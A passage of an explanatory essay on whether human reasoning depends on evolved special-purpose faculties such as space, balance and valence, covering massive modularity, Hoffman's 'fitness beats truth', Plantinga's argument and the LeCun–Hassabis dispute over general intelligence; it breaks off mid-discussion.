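# Is human cognition a special-purpose product of evolution, and what would that mean for general intelligence?

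## What the dispute is about

Natural selection shaped the human mind for survival and reproduction. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about what follows for human reasoning. Some hold that people reason, even about mathematics or law, with faculties that evolved for other purposes, such as the senses of space and balance and the feeling that things are good or bad. Others hold that people have a general ability to learn and reason that owes little to these faculties. AI has given the disagreement practical importance because it bears on whether a mind far more capable than a human one would think as people do, only better, or in some other way.

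A student solving the equation 3x + 5 = 20 subtracts 5 from both sides to keep the equation balanced, then divides both sides by 3 and finds that x is 5. Later she weighs two arguments about whether to change her course of study and feels that one is stronger. Her words for these steps come from space ("sides"), balance ("balanced", "weighs") and feeling ("feels"). The mental faculties for space, balance and feeling may help her reason, or they may only have supplied the vocabulary.

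The philosopher Mark Johnson thinks that bodily experience helps shape abstract thought. In *I. Embodied Cognition*, a summary of his research, he traces the idea to his studies of metaphor with George Lakoff. Height and quantity often increase together, as when water rises in a glass, and people speak of prices as going up. Lakoff and Johnson hypothesised that bodily patterns such as balance, verticality and containment, which they called image schemas, structure both abstract and concrete concepts. Johnson also gave feeling a place in the theory, and his later book *The Meaning of the Body* has a chapter on the aesthetics of reasoning and logic.

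The words alone are not enough to settle the matter. People still say that the sun rises, but astronomers do not rely on that phrase in their calculations. The idea of balance also differs from the sense of balance. A picture of a pair of scales may well help the student, but she could have got it from a textbook, and it need not depend on the organ in her inner ear that keeps her upright.

### Mechanisms and faculties

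A special-purpose mechanism is a mental process that evolved to solve one kind of problem and works well mainly on that kind. A general-purpose mechanism works on many kinds of problems, including kinds its owner's ancestors never met. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* quotes the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who expect the mind to contain hundreds or thousands of special-purpose mechanisms, a thesis known as massive modularity. The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes the opposing view that people learn all their significant mental procedures, and that the genome supplies only the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits.

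"Special-purpose" and "general-purpose" are best read as the ends of a scale, and much of the argument takes place between them. In Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman points out that Cosmides and Tooby themselves allowed for an "improvisational intelligence" that takes over where no dedicated mechanism exists. He also concedes that general intelligence could be described as special-purpose, specialised for complex and unpredictable situations. The commentary *Evolved computers with culture* draws on Barrett and Kurzban to argue that no defensible line divides the two sorts of mechanism.

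A general ability does not have to come from a general-purpose mechanism. A hospital can treat almost any illness, even though no one on its staff could do so alone. Yudkowsky (2002), an early theorist of AI, described general intelligence as a large system of interdependent processes, each internally specialised.

A separate distinction is between epistemic and non-epistemic faculties. A faculty is epistemic if natural selection favoured it for getting at what is true, and non-epistemic if selection favoured it for some other effect, such as keeping the body upright or steering it towards food. A non-epistemic faculty can still carry accurate information, because an animal that misjudges a fall gets hurt, but it may be accurate only as far as that effect requires. If such a faculty helps people to decide which of two arguments is better, its evolutionary history does not guarantee that it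 favours the true one.

The sense of space evolved to let an animal find its way and keep track of where things are. That purpose is near the border between epistemic and non-epistemic, since an animal gets home only if its record of places is roughly right. One well-known part of the machinery is the "place cells" in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. These cells fire when the animal is in a specific place, and *New Approaches to 3D Vision* recounts that neuroscientists found them in the early 1970s.

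The vestibular sense (the inner ear's sense of gravity, head movement and balance) evolved to steady the gaze and keep the body upright. Besnard, Lopez and colleagues (2015) write in *The Vestibular System in Cognitive and Memory Processes in Mammalians* that it is more than 500 million years old. Its signals also reach many parts of the cortex and, according to *The state of vestibular neurology*, help build the brain's representation of the body in space. This makes it at least anatomically possible that the vestibular sense plays a role in thought.

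Valence is the felt or computed goodness or badness of a thing, a thought or a prospect. *Consciousness at sea* quotes the philosopher Walter Veit, on whose account valence evolved as a common currency for comparing the actions open to an animal. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* defines valenced states by their effects on motivation, learning and action, without assuming that the animal feels them. By that standard, a machine might have valence without feeling anything.

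### Four claims of dependence

A person who says that reasoning depends on one of these faculties may be making any of four claims.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, could not see how it had given foragers a brain fit for mathematics and philosophy, which they had no use for. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human development. The psychologist Steven Pinker answers Wallace in *The cognitive niche* (2010) with a claim about the origin of abstract reasoning. He argues that people evolved to reason about objects, forces, paths and other people's intentions, and later applied the same faculties to abstract subjects through metaphor.

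The use claim is that reasoning draws on the faculty now. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* describes one version, in which the hippocampus and nearby brain regions map "conceptual spaces" as well as physical ones. Similar things lie close together in a conceptual space, so comparing two ideas would be something like measuring the distance between two places.

The human necessity claim is that reasoning fails in people who lack a given faculty. Applied to the sense of balance, it would mean that a child born without working vestibular organs could not learn algebra properly, if at all.

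To claim that the faculty is necessary in principle is to claim that no reasoner of any kind could do without it. This is hard to defend for simple equations, because computer algebra programs solve 3x + 5 = 20 without a sense of balance. A defender has to either deny that these programs reason or limit the claim to harder kinds of thought. Either way, the dispute is then about what counts as reasoning.

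Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. The inner ear shows that a trait's present use can differ from its original one. Its hearing part evolved from its balance part, as *Appropriate Vestibular Stimulation in Children and Adolescents* notes, yet people who lose their sense of balance can still hear music. An exaptation is a trait that evolved for one function, or for none, and later took on another. Mastrogiorgio, Felin and colleagues (2022), in *More Thumbs Than Rules*, argue that human rationality is an exaptation and compare it to feathers, which first kept animals warm and later served flight. They also warn against inferring a trait's origin from its current use. A footballer tracks a high ball by moving so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, but predators used the same rule long before football, so its usefulness in the game cannot explain its origin.

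The use claim is also ambiguous. *The relation between finger gnosis and mathematical ability* defends the hypothesis that a small brain circuit performs one low-level operation, which evolution reuses in many tasks, much as programmers reuse a component. A circuit might then serve both posture and algebra without any sensation of balance entering the algebra. Mok and Love (2019), in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models*, applied a general learning procedure that groups similar inputs into clusters to navigation tasks. Units resembling place cells emerged, as did units resembling grid cells, which fire at many locations in a hexagonal pattern. Applied to conceptual tasks, the procedure gave representations closer to human conceptual knowledge. If they are right, an overlap in how the brain handles space and concepts is not evidence that thought borrows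 a spatial faculty, because a general-purpose mechanism would produce the same overlap.

People may be able to reason without a faculty that most of them use for it. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, explain this by degeneracy, which means that different brain systems can produce the same behaviour. For example, someone can recall that two items belong together by retrieving the pair as a single unit, or by retrieving both items and the link between them. The hippocampus is more likely to take part in the second case. Similarly, one student might balance an equation by trial and error while another applies a memorised rule.

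In the study of language, too, people have inferred that any learner must need what humans need. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates two claims that are sometimes conflated: that no statistical learner could master grammar without built-in grammatical knowledge, and that children could not do so from the speech they hear. A large language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and usually trained further, by reward, to answer questions and solve problems. Such models have apparently learned syntax without innate grammar, which is evidence against the claim about all learners. It does not refute the claim about children, because nobody yet knows whether such a model could learn as efficiently as a child from the same input.

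The claim that the faculty is necessary is easier to disprove than to prove. A single competent machine without the faculty would show that it isn't necessary in principle, and a single competent person without it would show that it isn't necessary even for humans. Neither case would disprove the claim about how the faculty originated.

### What "different in kind" can mean

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems over a wide range of tasks. Part of the dispute is how wide that range must be, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have argued in public over whether human intelligence counts as general at all. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, treats generality as a matter of degree. The chess computer Deep Blue could not play checkers. The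 algorithms behind AlphaGo, which mastered Go, could also play excellent chess and Atari video games, but they could not fetch milk from a shop. A mouse can learn a maze, and people have learned to build moon rockets, though nothing in their ancestors' lives prepared them for it. The article judges generality by how much a mind can learn rather than how much it knows. By that standard, humans are highly general but not universal, because they cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs do.

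The claim that superhuman intelligence would be "different in kind" can be weak or strong. The weak claim is only that the mind would be faster or larger, and would do a mathematician's year of work in an afternoon. Given a year, the mathematician could still follow the work, and many people would call this a difference of degree.

The phrase may instead mean that the mind would use concepts that people lack but could learn. Human history has smaller examples of this. Mathematicians took centuries to accept zero and negative numbers as numbers, and schoolchildren now learn both.

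In its strongest sense, the phrase means that the mind would reach results that people could not understand with any help, even patient teaching and unlimited time, just as a mouse could not understand a moon rocket. This sense needs a standard of understanding, because a person might check a million-line proof line by line, confirm that every step follows, and still have no idea why the theorem is true.

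The extension view holds that superhuman intelligence would be human thought made faster, larger or better. It allows for any amount of speed and memory, and for new concepts if people could learn them. The difference view holds that superhuman intelligence would differ from human thought in kind. It departs most clearly from the extension view in claiming that some results would always be inaccessible to people. Theorists can disagree about which view new but learnable concepts fit, even when they are describing the same event. An extension theorist can say that people have always acquired concepts, while a difference theorist can say that these ones would not have come from human faculties.

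This is why arguments about the limits of biology settle less than they seem to. The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the trade-offs that constrain human cognition need not limit an artificial superintelligence. That may well be true, but a mind without one of our limits on memory or energy could still just think more of the same kinds of thoughts that humans do.

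Settling how human reasoning works would not settle what superhuman intelligence would be like. If human thought leans heavily on space, balance and valence, a mind without them might think in ways foreign to us. But a language model learns from text written by people with all three faculties, and it may take over their concepts along with their words. If human reasoning is instead thoroughly general, people might eventually be able to follow any result, or the small size of human memory might still keep some results out of reach.

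### What each kind of evidence can test

Evolutionary arguments concern the origin of human cognition. They can make it plausible that the capacity for geometry evolved from wayfinding, but they can rarely show that it did. Mathematical theory concerns what is necessary in principle and how general any learner could be, but it does not establish what brains actually do.

The natural way to test whether reasoning uses a faculty is an experiment that disturbs or engages the faculty and looks for a change in reasoning. Brain recordings give weaker support. *Metabolic lesion-deficit mapping of human cognition* points out that imaging studies cannot distinguish the regions a behaviour needs from those that happen to be active at the same time. Genon and colleagues add that a task may demand more attention than its control task, which alone can produce a difference in activity.

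Researchers can test whether human cognition depends on a faculty by studying people who have lost it or never had it. The best-known case in the study of memory is the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed parts of his brain, including most of the hippocampus. Such cases are more reliable as evidence that a faculty is unnecessary than as evidence that it is necessary. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses the biologist Grobstein's view that damage can prove that the surviving circuits are sufficient for a behaviour, but not that the lost ones were necessary. The paper allows for exceptions, such as when the damage has the same effect in everyone and that effect does not change over time. It also raises the question of whether a region was "necessary" if the symptom fades once other circuits adapt.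 Someone who reasons well without a sense of balance is therefore more informative than someone without one who reasons badly, because the bad reasoning may have another cause.

Comparisons across people, species and cultures show which abilities rise and fall together. A strong correlation between abilities suggests a general-purpose mechanism but does not prove one. Kaufman notes in Scientific American that harmful mutations could produce the same pattern by impairing many separate mechanisms at once.

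Researchers can use AI systems to test whether an ability requires, in principle, the faculties that humans use for it. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) applies this reasoning to language: if a network learns some feature of language from text alone, that is evidence that the feature requires neither innate grammar nor interaction with the physical world. Researchers can also train a network from scratch on artificial data, which they cannot do with a child. People wrote most training text, which weakens the inference, because a model may reproduce the results of human faculties that it lacks. AI systems are also the most direct evidence about superhuman thought. Programs already play chess better than any person, and strong players can study the games to find out how much of the play they can learn.

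## Evolutionary arguments about what minds are built for

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby make the best-known evolutionary argument for special-purpose mechanisms. They argue that natural selection can build complex machinery only for problems that recur over many generations, that what counts as success differs between these problems, and that a learner with no built-in content would face too many possibilities to make progress. If all this is right, an evolved mind should contain many special-purpose mechanisms. Most critics accept that some of the mind is specialised, but they dispute how far each of these points supports the conclusion.

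### Dedicated and improvisational intelligence

Cosmides and Tooby call a mechanism's ability to solve the problems it evolved for "dedicated intelligence". Such a mechanism can be very simple. A tick, for example, has a circuit that links its smell receptors to its motor nerves. When it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, it drops from its tree and usually lands on a mammal, without needing any idea of a mammal or of a goal.

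Dedicated intelligence can also be intricate. Human vision corrects for changes in daylight, so a banana looks yellow at both noon and sunset, even though it reflects far more red light at sunset. The correction fails under the sodium lamps of a car park, a kind of light our ancestors never encountered, and red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown.

"Improvisational intelligence" is the ability to exploit conditions that are new, local or temporary. !Kung San hunters in southern Africa, for example, tip their arrows with poison from the larvae of one local beetle species. Most human populations have never had access to that beetle, and many have not used arrows, so selection cannot have built a mechanism for this practice. Cosmides and Tooby think that improvisational intelligence explains much less of human behaviour than social scientists have supposed, and that nobody yet has a full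 account of how it could have evolved.

### Recurrent problems and unpredictable ones

A gene spreads through a species only if it keeps helping its carriers over many generations and in most of the places where the species lives. Cosmides and Tooby infer that evolved mechanisms must exploit features of the world that stayed the same for that long. For example, animals usually know about what they are looking at, so a mechanism that reads the direction of their gaze can bring a net benefit even if it is often wrong.

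Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, object that the environment in which humans evolved was not stable. During the Pleistocene, when the human brain did most of its growing, climate swings turned dense forest into cold steppe and back. The swings followed no regular cycle, and some took only decades. Mental mechanisms adapted to one habitat would have failed when that habitat disappeared, whereas a general ability to learn and plan would have stayed useful.

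They also cite animals that solve problems their ancestors never met. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, and some of his ravens soon worked out how to pull up a length of string with the beak, hold it down with a foot and pull again. Observers have also recorded more new ways of getting food among groups of birds with relatively large forebrains. House sparrows, for example, have triggered the automatic doors of a bus station. This is good evidence that flexible behaviour is useful and is associated with larger brains, but it is weaker evidence for a general-purpose mechanism, because a bird with many special-purpose mechanisms might also be inventive.

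Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, replies that nothing can be an adaptation to novelty, because a truly new problem has not happened before and so cannot have exerted selection over generations. Chiappe and MacDonald widen the definition of an adaptation to get around this, but they still require a trait to have helped "with sufficient frequency", which, Koenigshofer points out, means that the problems must have recurred. He proposes that new problems differ in their details but share abstract relations such as similarity, covariation and cause. Those relations were always present, so selection could build mechanisms that rely on them.

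The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Selection does need something to recur, but what recurs can be abstract enough to yield a very general ability. Unpredictability can itself recur. If conditions change every few generations, a gene that improves learning helps each time, though no two changes are alike. The mechanisms that Koenigshofer describes would also be general-purpose in the ordinary sense. A mechanism for finding causes works on beetle larvae and on car engines, and the fact that causes are an old feature of the world does little to narrow its range.

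### Different standards of success

Cosmides and Tooby imagine an engineer who designs a woman to make every choice by the criteria for choosing nutritious food. When she has to choose a mate, she picks a goat's cheese pizza. People need different standards for choosing food, choosing mates and finding their way home, and they cannot always learn these standards from experience.

*Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (Samuels, 1998) presents helping relatives as the evolutionary psychologists' hardest case for general-purpose learning to explain. Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when the helper's loss, measured in offspring, is less than the relative's gain multiplied by how closely the two are related. Full siblings are related by a half, so a sacrifice for a full sister has to bring her more than twice what the helper loses. Nobody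 could learn this by trial and error, because the effect shows up only in the numbers of descendants over many generations. If people follow the rule even roughly, they must have inherited some tendency to do so.

Cosmides and Tooby conclude that the mind must have at least as many independent mechanisms as there are standards that cannot be reduced to one another, which is how they arrive at hundreds or thousands of mechanisms. Brase (2014) defends the same step in *The nature of thinking, shallow and deep*, arguing that a standard broad enough to cover food, homes, partners and investments would amount to little more than "Don't screw up."

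But the same method can solve problems that have separate standards. Chiappe and MacDonald give the example of a hungry child, who can cry for a parent, copy someone who has found food, stumble on a new source or work out a plan. Hunger makes food worth seeking, and the child knows the problem is solved when the hunger stops. Evolution had to supply the hunger, but one general reasoning ability could serve hunger and every other motive. Valence would then be central to human thought even if people reasoned the same way about every problem, because it would determine what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution.

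Cosmides and Tooby also have evidence that some of the methods are specialised. In experiments by the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, autistic people could tell which of four sweets a cartoon character was looking at but not which one he wanted, a question that most three-year-olds can answer. Some of those who fail such tests have a normal IQ and reason well about machines. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, tend to be good at working out other people's mental states but have great difficulty with simple spatial tasks. The contrast is not entirely clean, because many autistic people pass tests of this kind. It still suggests that reasoning about minds and reasoning about space rely on partly different machinery, though it falls far short of showing that there are hundreds of specialised mechanisms.

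### Too many possibilities

An animal with ten possible actions at each of ten steps has ten billion sequences to choose from. This growth in the number of options is called combinatorial explosion. Cosmides and Tooby argue that each increase in a system's generality makes the explosion much worse, and that a fully general mind would still be searching through its options when a predator attacked.

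Built-in assumptions reduce the number of explanations a learner has to consider. Infants of two and a half months assume that a bounded surface moving as a unit is a single object, and they are surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another. A baby without such assumptions would have to consider the possibility that objects merge like droplets of mercury. General rules of logic and probability would not help it much, because they apply to every subject only by containing no information about any particular one.

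Samuels accepts that a mind needs such assumptions but denies that it needs a separate mechanism for each set of them. On what he calls the library model, a person is born with specialised bodies of knowledge about objects, numbers or other minds, and uses the same general machinery to reason with all of them. The model allows for modules in vision or language, but not for a separate module for each kind of reasoning.

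This is a strong objection, because a general system, as defined in the argument from combinatorial explosion, lacks both specialised procedures and specialised knowledge, whereas the library model's machinery has plenty of knowledge to narrow its search. The evidence from infants fits the library model as well as it fits massive modularity. A baby could be surprised because a dedicated object-tracking mechanism has failed, or because a general mechanism has drawn on an innate belief that solid things are solid. Cosmides and Tooby come close to the library model themselves when they allow that content-free rules of inference might work well inside a "guiding matrix" of specialisations.

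In *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler and the psychologist Anthony Atkinson distinguish whether a mind's information is specialised from whether its mechanisms are. They think specialised information is indispensable, which leaves two serious candidates: the library model, in which general mechanisms use specialised information, and a mind whose mechanisms are specialised too. They grant that a mind of the first kind might have solved all the problems our ancestors faced. But selection keeps the design that does best, and they read the AI research of the time, around 2000, as showing that such a mind would have lost to more specialised rivals. General learning methods have since overtaken hand-built programs at recognising images and translating languages, so this part of their case now looks much weaker.

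They also find that the basic terms are hard to define. They define a domain as an adaptive problem or a set of suitably related ones, but have trouble saying what "suitably related" means. For example, avoiding snakes and avoiding leopards could be two separate problems or parts of one problem, avoiding predators. The number of special-purpose mechanisms in the mind depends partly on how such problems are counted, and biological facts may not settle that.

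### Who sorts the inputs?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised the word "module" in 1983, but he thought that only the mind's peripheral systems, chiefly perception and language, were modular. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) he argued that a mind made only of modules could not work. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (Pietraszewski and Wertz, 2021) quotes him as saying that "Mechanisms that operate as modules presuppose mechanisms that don't". Suppose one mechanism reasons about bargains and another about poisons. If a neighbour offers you wild mushrooms in exchange for firewood, something has to recognise the offer as a bargain and the mushrooms as a possible poison before either mechanism can begin. If a single sorter does both, it is more general than the mechanisms it serves. If each mechanism has its own sorter, something has to select the input for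 each sorter, and so on back to the senses, which do not identify anything as a bargain.

*Enzymatic Computation and Cognitive Modularity* (2005), by the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett, answers by comparing mental mechanisms to enzymes. In a cell, enzymes and molecules mix and each enzyme binds whatever fits it, so nothing has to direct each molecule to the right enzyme. Mental mechanisms might likewise share a pool of information, each reacting only to its own triggers. Several of Cosmides and Tooby's examples would work this way. The mechanism for inferring what others think and want, for instance, responds to the sight of eyes or of something moving by itself, so people seldom attribute desires to boulders.

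Barrett's answer is convincing where a simple cue, such as eyes, marks the problem. It is less convincing for a tax return or a mathematical conjecture, which have no such cue. Fodor also held that anything people know can be relevant when they decide what to believe. For example, a detective may solve a murder because she remembers something about tides. If Fodor is right, the case for some general-purpose machinery is strongest for abstract thought.

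Pietraszewski and Wertz think this whole debate rests on confusing levels of description. One can describe the taste of vanilla ice cream, the structure of the vanillin molecule or the physics of its particles, but looking for the taste inside a drawing of the molecule would be a mistake. They argue that the mind can also be described at three levels. The intentional level describes a person who believes, wants and decides. The functional level describes only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the implementational level describes brain tissue.

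In their view Fodor was working at the intentional level. He noticed that you can know that two drawn monsters are the same size and still see one as larger, so he called a process a module if it was closed to what the person knows. Evolutionary psychologists were working at the functional level and meant any mechanism with a job to do. At that level no mechanism has access to everything, and the central self is itself the work of many mechanisms. Each side therefore heard the other saying something absurd. *Modularity in cognition* had already complained that critics of massive modularity ignored its main point, functional specialisation. (*Modularity in cognition* nevertheless kept the word "module", which Pietraszewski and Wertz want psychologists to give up.)

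Their diagnosis explains why the quarrel over the word has lasted so long, but it does not settle how general the mind is. Samuels's question is already at the functional level. He asks whether the same mechanism reasons about both bargains and poisons, and that remains a real question even when the levels are carefully distinguished.

### How an evolved brain could be general

Cosmides and Tooby write that evolution seems to offer a choice between "general ineptitude" and "narrow competences". They propose bundling the narrow competences together. A person can regard the same man as a heavy object, an animal, a mind, somebody's son or a possible partner, and different evolved rules apply under each description. The situation may be unique as a combination even though every element is familiar. They predict that improvisation should stall when the elements themselves are new, and they think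 it does.

Bundling creates another problem, because information that is true only locally can be dangerous when applied more widely. "The mushrooms are edible" may be true here but false, and deadly to believe, three miles away. If Bo believes his arrows are at the camp, that predicts where he will look, but the arrows may be somewhere else. Cosmides and Tooby propose that the human mind has a set of adaptations, which they call scope syntax, for tagging information with the place, time or person for which it holds. The same tags let people reason about things that have not happened. A parent can imagine leaving a knife at the edge of the counter, realize that the baby would reach for it, and put the knife away without believing that the baby was hurt.

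The economist Robin Hanson offers a simpler picture on his blog, Overcoming Bias, also based on the chemistry of cells. Single-celled organisms live by turning the materials they find into the ones they need, using enzymes to drive the reactions. The more adaptable organisms make far more kinds of enzyme than any one environment requires. Making the surplus takes extra resources, but it gives them many routes to the same product, so evolution can find improvements by blind search without getting stuck. Hanson illustrates this with a toy computer circuit in which four logic gates are enough to turn four inputs into any pattern of four outputs, but random changes find new patterns easily only when there are about sixteen gates.

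Hanson suggests that a general brain may likewise have an extra-large toolbox of mental modules and some simple ways of searching for useful combinations. The search would happen through evolution, individual learning and culture. He points out that people use less of the brain as they get better at a task, and that many recover abilities after brain damage, sometimes after losing half the brain. These facts do not favour his account over its main rival, because they would be expected both of a brain with spare tools and of one that consisted mostly of general learning machinery.

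Hanson's account shows where a massively modular mind would get its generality. His "simple general ways to search" work on tools of every kind, which makes them a modest general-purpose mechanism. Something similar is true of scope syntax. Even if the mind is as heavily specialised as these accounts suggest, some of its machinery has to be general enough to join the rest together.

### Whether selection favours accurate minds

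Natural selection can preserve a mechanism that doesn't give a true picture of the world. In one of Cosmides and Tooby's examples, a male robin attacks a tuft of red feathers as though it were a rival. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman believes that all human perception similarly fails to show the world as it is. In *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2015), Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare what we see to the icons on a computer desktop, which help us use the computer by hiding its inner workings.

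His argument rests on a result he and his colleagues call "fitness beats truth". In a constructed example of this result, an agent compares two sites, each with 1 to 9 units of a resource, where every amount is equally likely. Too little or too much is bad, as with salt, so the amounts 1 to 9 have fitness values of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The agent can distinguish only two categories. It chooses the site in the better category, or either one if both look the same.

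Suppose one agent sorts sites by amount and sees 1–4 as "little" and 5–9 as "much". Sites with "much" yield 5 on average and sites with "little" yield 4. The chance that at least one of the two sites has "much" is 65 in 81, so the agent gets about 4.80 a turn (65/81 × 5 + 16/81 × 4). A rival sorts by payoff and sees 3–7 as "good" and the rest as "bad". Good sites yield 6.6 on average and bad ones yield 2. The chance that at least one site is good is again 65 in 81, so the rival gets about 5.69 a turn. The rival cannot tell a nearly empty site from a full one, but its descendants would take over the population.

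Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues generalised the point in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). They compared two strategies. One estimates the true state of the world and then acts on the estimate, while the other tracks only expected payoff. If the payoffs and starting probabilities are drawn at random, the payoff strategy is strictly better with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of perceptions the creature can have. For a creature with 101 perceptions, this minimum is 98 per cent.

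The theorem is weaker evidence against accurate perception than this figure suggests. Its truth-seeking strategy uses only the single most likely state of the world. An agent that tracked the probability of every possible state could calculate the expected payoffs and do exactly as well as the payoff strategy. The theorem also assumes payoffs drawn at random, with no relation to the structure of the world, whereas for real animals ten berries are usually worth about as much as eleven.

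The more important case is when the same two agents also face a second task, equally often, in which the payoff is simply the amount. The agent that sorts by amount now earns about 6.11. The agent that sorts by the first task's payoff earns 5.00, no more than it would get by choosing blindly, because its "good" and "bad" sites hold the same amount on average.

| How the agent sorts the sites | Middling amounts pay best | Larger amounts pay more | Both tasks |
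|---|---|---|---|
| By amount (1–4, 5–9) | 4.80 | 6.11 | 10.91 |
| By payoff in the salt-like task (3–7, the rest) | 5.69 | 5.00 | 10.69 |
| By amount, with a better dividing line (1–3, 4–9) | 5.07 | 6.00 | 11.07 |
| By a separate scheme for each task | 5.69 | 6.11 | 11.80 |

Over both tasks together, the accurate agent does slightly better. No other division of the nine amounts into two groups beats the 11.07 in the third row, and the only one that equals it (1–6 against 7–9) also separates smaller amounts from larger ones. With the original dividing line, the accurate agent does better overall as long as the second task makes up more than four-ninths of its life.

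Berke, Walter-Terrill, Jara-Ettinger and Scholl made this reply with evolutionary simulations in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). Their agents' goals changed, but their perceptual systems could not change to match. The more goals a single system had to serve, the more evolution favoured one that represented the world accurately. People also want different things from the same objects at different times, while their perceptual systems stay mostly the same.

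The philosopher Manolo Martínez reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019). He argues that Hoffman's result holds for agents that act on a single cue, but fails when an agent has to combine information from several sources to find out what is useful. Suppose the agent in the example learns from its body whether it needs a middling amount or as much as possible. Vision alone cannot indicate the payoff, because the payoff also depends on that need, so the most useful thing vision can indicate is the amount.

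The last row of the table bears on the dispute about modules, because an animal with a separate perceptual scheme for each task would earn 11.80 and beat every shared scheme. Special-purpose perception is therefore better if the tasks are few and the extra machinery needs few resources. As tasks multiply, separate schemes require more resources, and no animal can have a scheme ready for a task that none of its ancestors faced. A shared, accurate record is useful for such tasks too. Wheeler and Atkinson tentatively suggest that fairly general mechanisms might evolve from several related selection pressures acting at once, and the example shows one way this could happen. It also suggests that accuracy and generality tend to evolve together.

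The replies to Hoffman support the limited claim that perception serving many purposes will preserve the differences and the order that matter to those purposes. They do not prove that people see the world as it is. The example assumes that amounts are real, and an agent that felt large amounts as warm and small ones as cold would do just as well as one that counted them.

### Plantinga's argument against trusting evolved reason

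The philosopher Alvin Plantinga extends the worry from perception to belief, in an argument he first published in 1993 and restated in *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011). He considers the possibility that evolution produced our minds and no God guided it. Selection favours behaviour that helps us survive and reproduce, and false beliefs can lead to such behaviour. In his example, a man named Paul meets a tiger, thinks it is a friendly pet and wants to stroke it. But Paul also believes that the best way to stroke a tiger is to run away from it, so he survives. Plantinga concludes that if our minds evolved without guidance, the probability that they are reliable is low, or at least that we cannot say it is high. He argues that anyone who accepts this has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including the belief that unguided evolution produced them.

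Part of the argument is a probability calculation. If each of a thousand independent beliefs has an even chance of being true, the probability that three-quarters of them are true is below 1 in 10<sup>58</sup>. The calculation is correct, but beliefs are not independent, because a limited number of faculties each produce a great many of them.

"Fitness beats truth" supports Plantinga less than it seems to. The winning agent in the salt-like task succeeds with a distorted picture of its world, but, like Paul, it has only one task. If Paul had other desires, his false beliefs would get in the way. If he believed that running away was how to get close to an animal, he would never catch a goat, and if he believed that tigers were pets, he would leave his children with one. A false belief that happens to work with one desire will usually fail with another. Creatures that use the same beliefs for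 many purposes are therefore under pressure to get them roughly right, for the same reason that sorting by amount won over the two tasks together.

Plantinga has a better reply than the example of Paul. Beliefs might be systematically false in a way that never affects behaviour. He imagines people who think everything is a witch, so they believe that one witch is edible and another bites. They would live as successfully as we do. The simulations cannot rule this out, because they test only whether a creature's representations preserve the right distinctions. But the witch-believers do preserve those distinctions, so they reason correctly about what will feed them and what will bite, and their error is confined to a belief that makes no practical difference.

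His argument retains some force there. Our ancestors had many uses for true beliefs about food, weather and one another, but none for true beliefs about the origin of the universe or the existence of God. Selection therefore gives us some reason to trust ordinary judgement and very little direct reason to trust metaphysics. Science is better placed than metaphysics because people test its theories with instruments whose readings they can check by ordinary sight and counting. Hoffman's own theory relies on the same distinction. He needs logic and mathematics to prove his theorem, and he says his argument is about perception and does not undermine them.

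## Mathematical arguments about how general any mind can be

LeCun and Hassabis began arguing publicly in December 2025 about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a podcast interview that it only seems general. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports his view that people are general over the problems they can imagine but don't notice the many they can't. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, one of his examples was chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory to search through possible moves as a computer does. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said his group at Meta avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because human intelligence is "quite specialized".

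Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he thinks that a system designed like the brain, or like today's large AI models, could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

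Each side cites a correct mathematical result, but neither result settles how general people are. LeCun and his colleagues use the "no free lunch" theorem, which limits what any one method can do across all possible problems. Hassabis uses Alan Turing's discovery that a single machine can do the work of every other computing machine.

### The case that humans are specialised

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed his claim into a paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people seem general only because we measure generality by what people can do. Evolution made humans remarkably adaptable, but only within the range of tasks that mattered for survival. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, yet it is not hard to write a program that plays far better than he does.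 They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

They also answer Hassabis. They doubt that the brain is even roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, but say that equivalence would not matter, because real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

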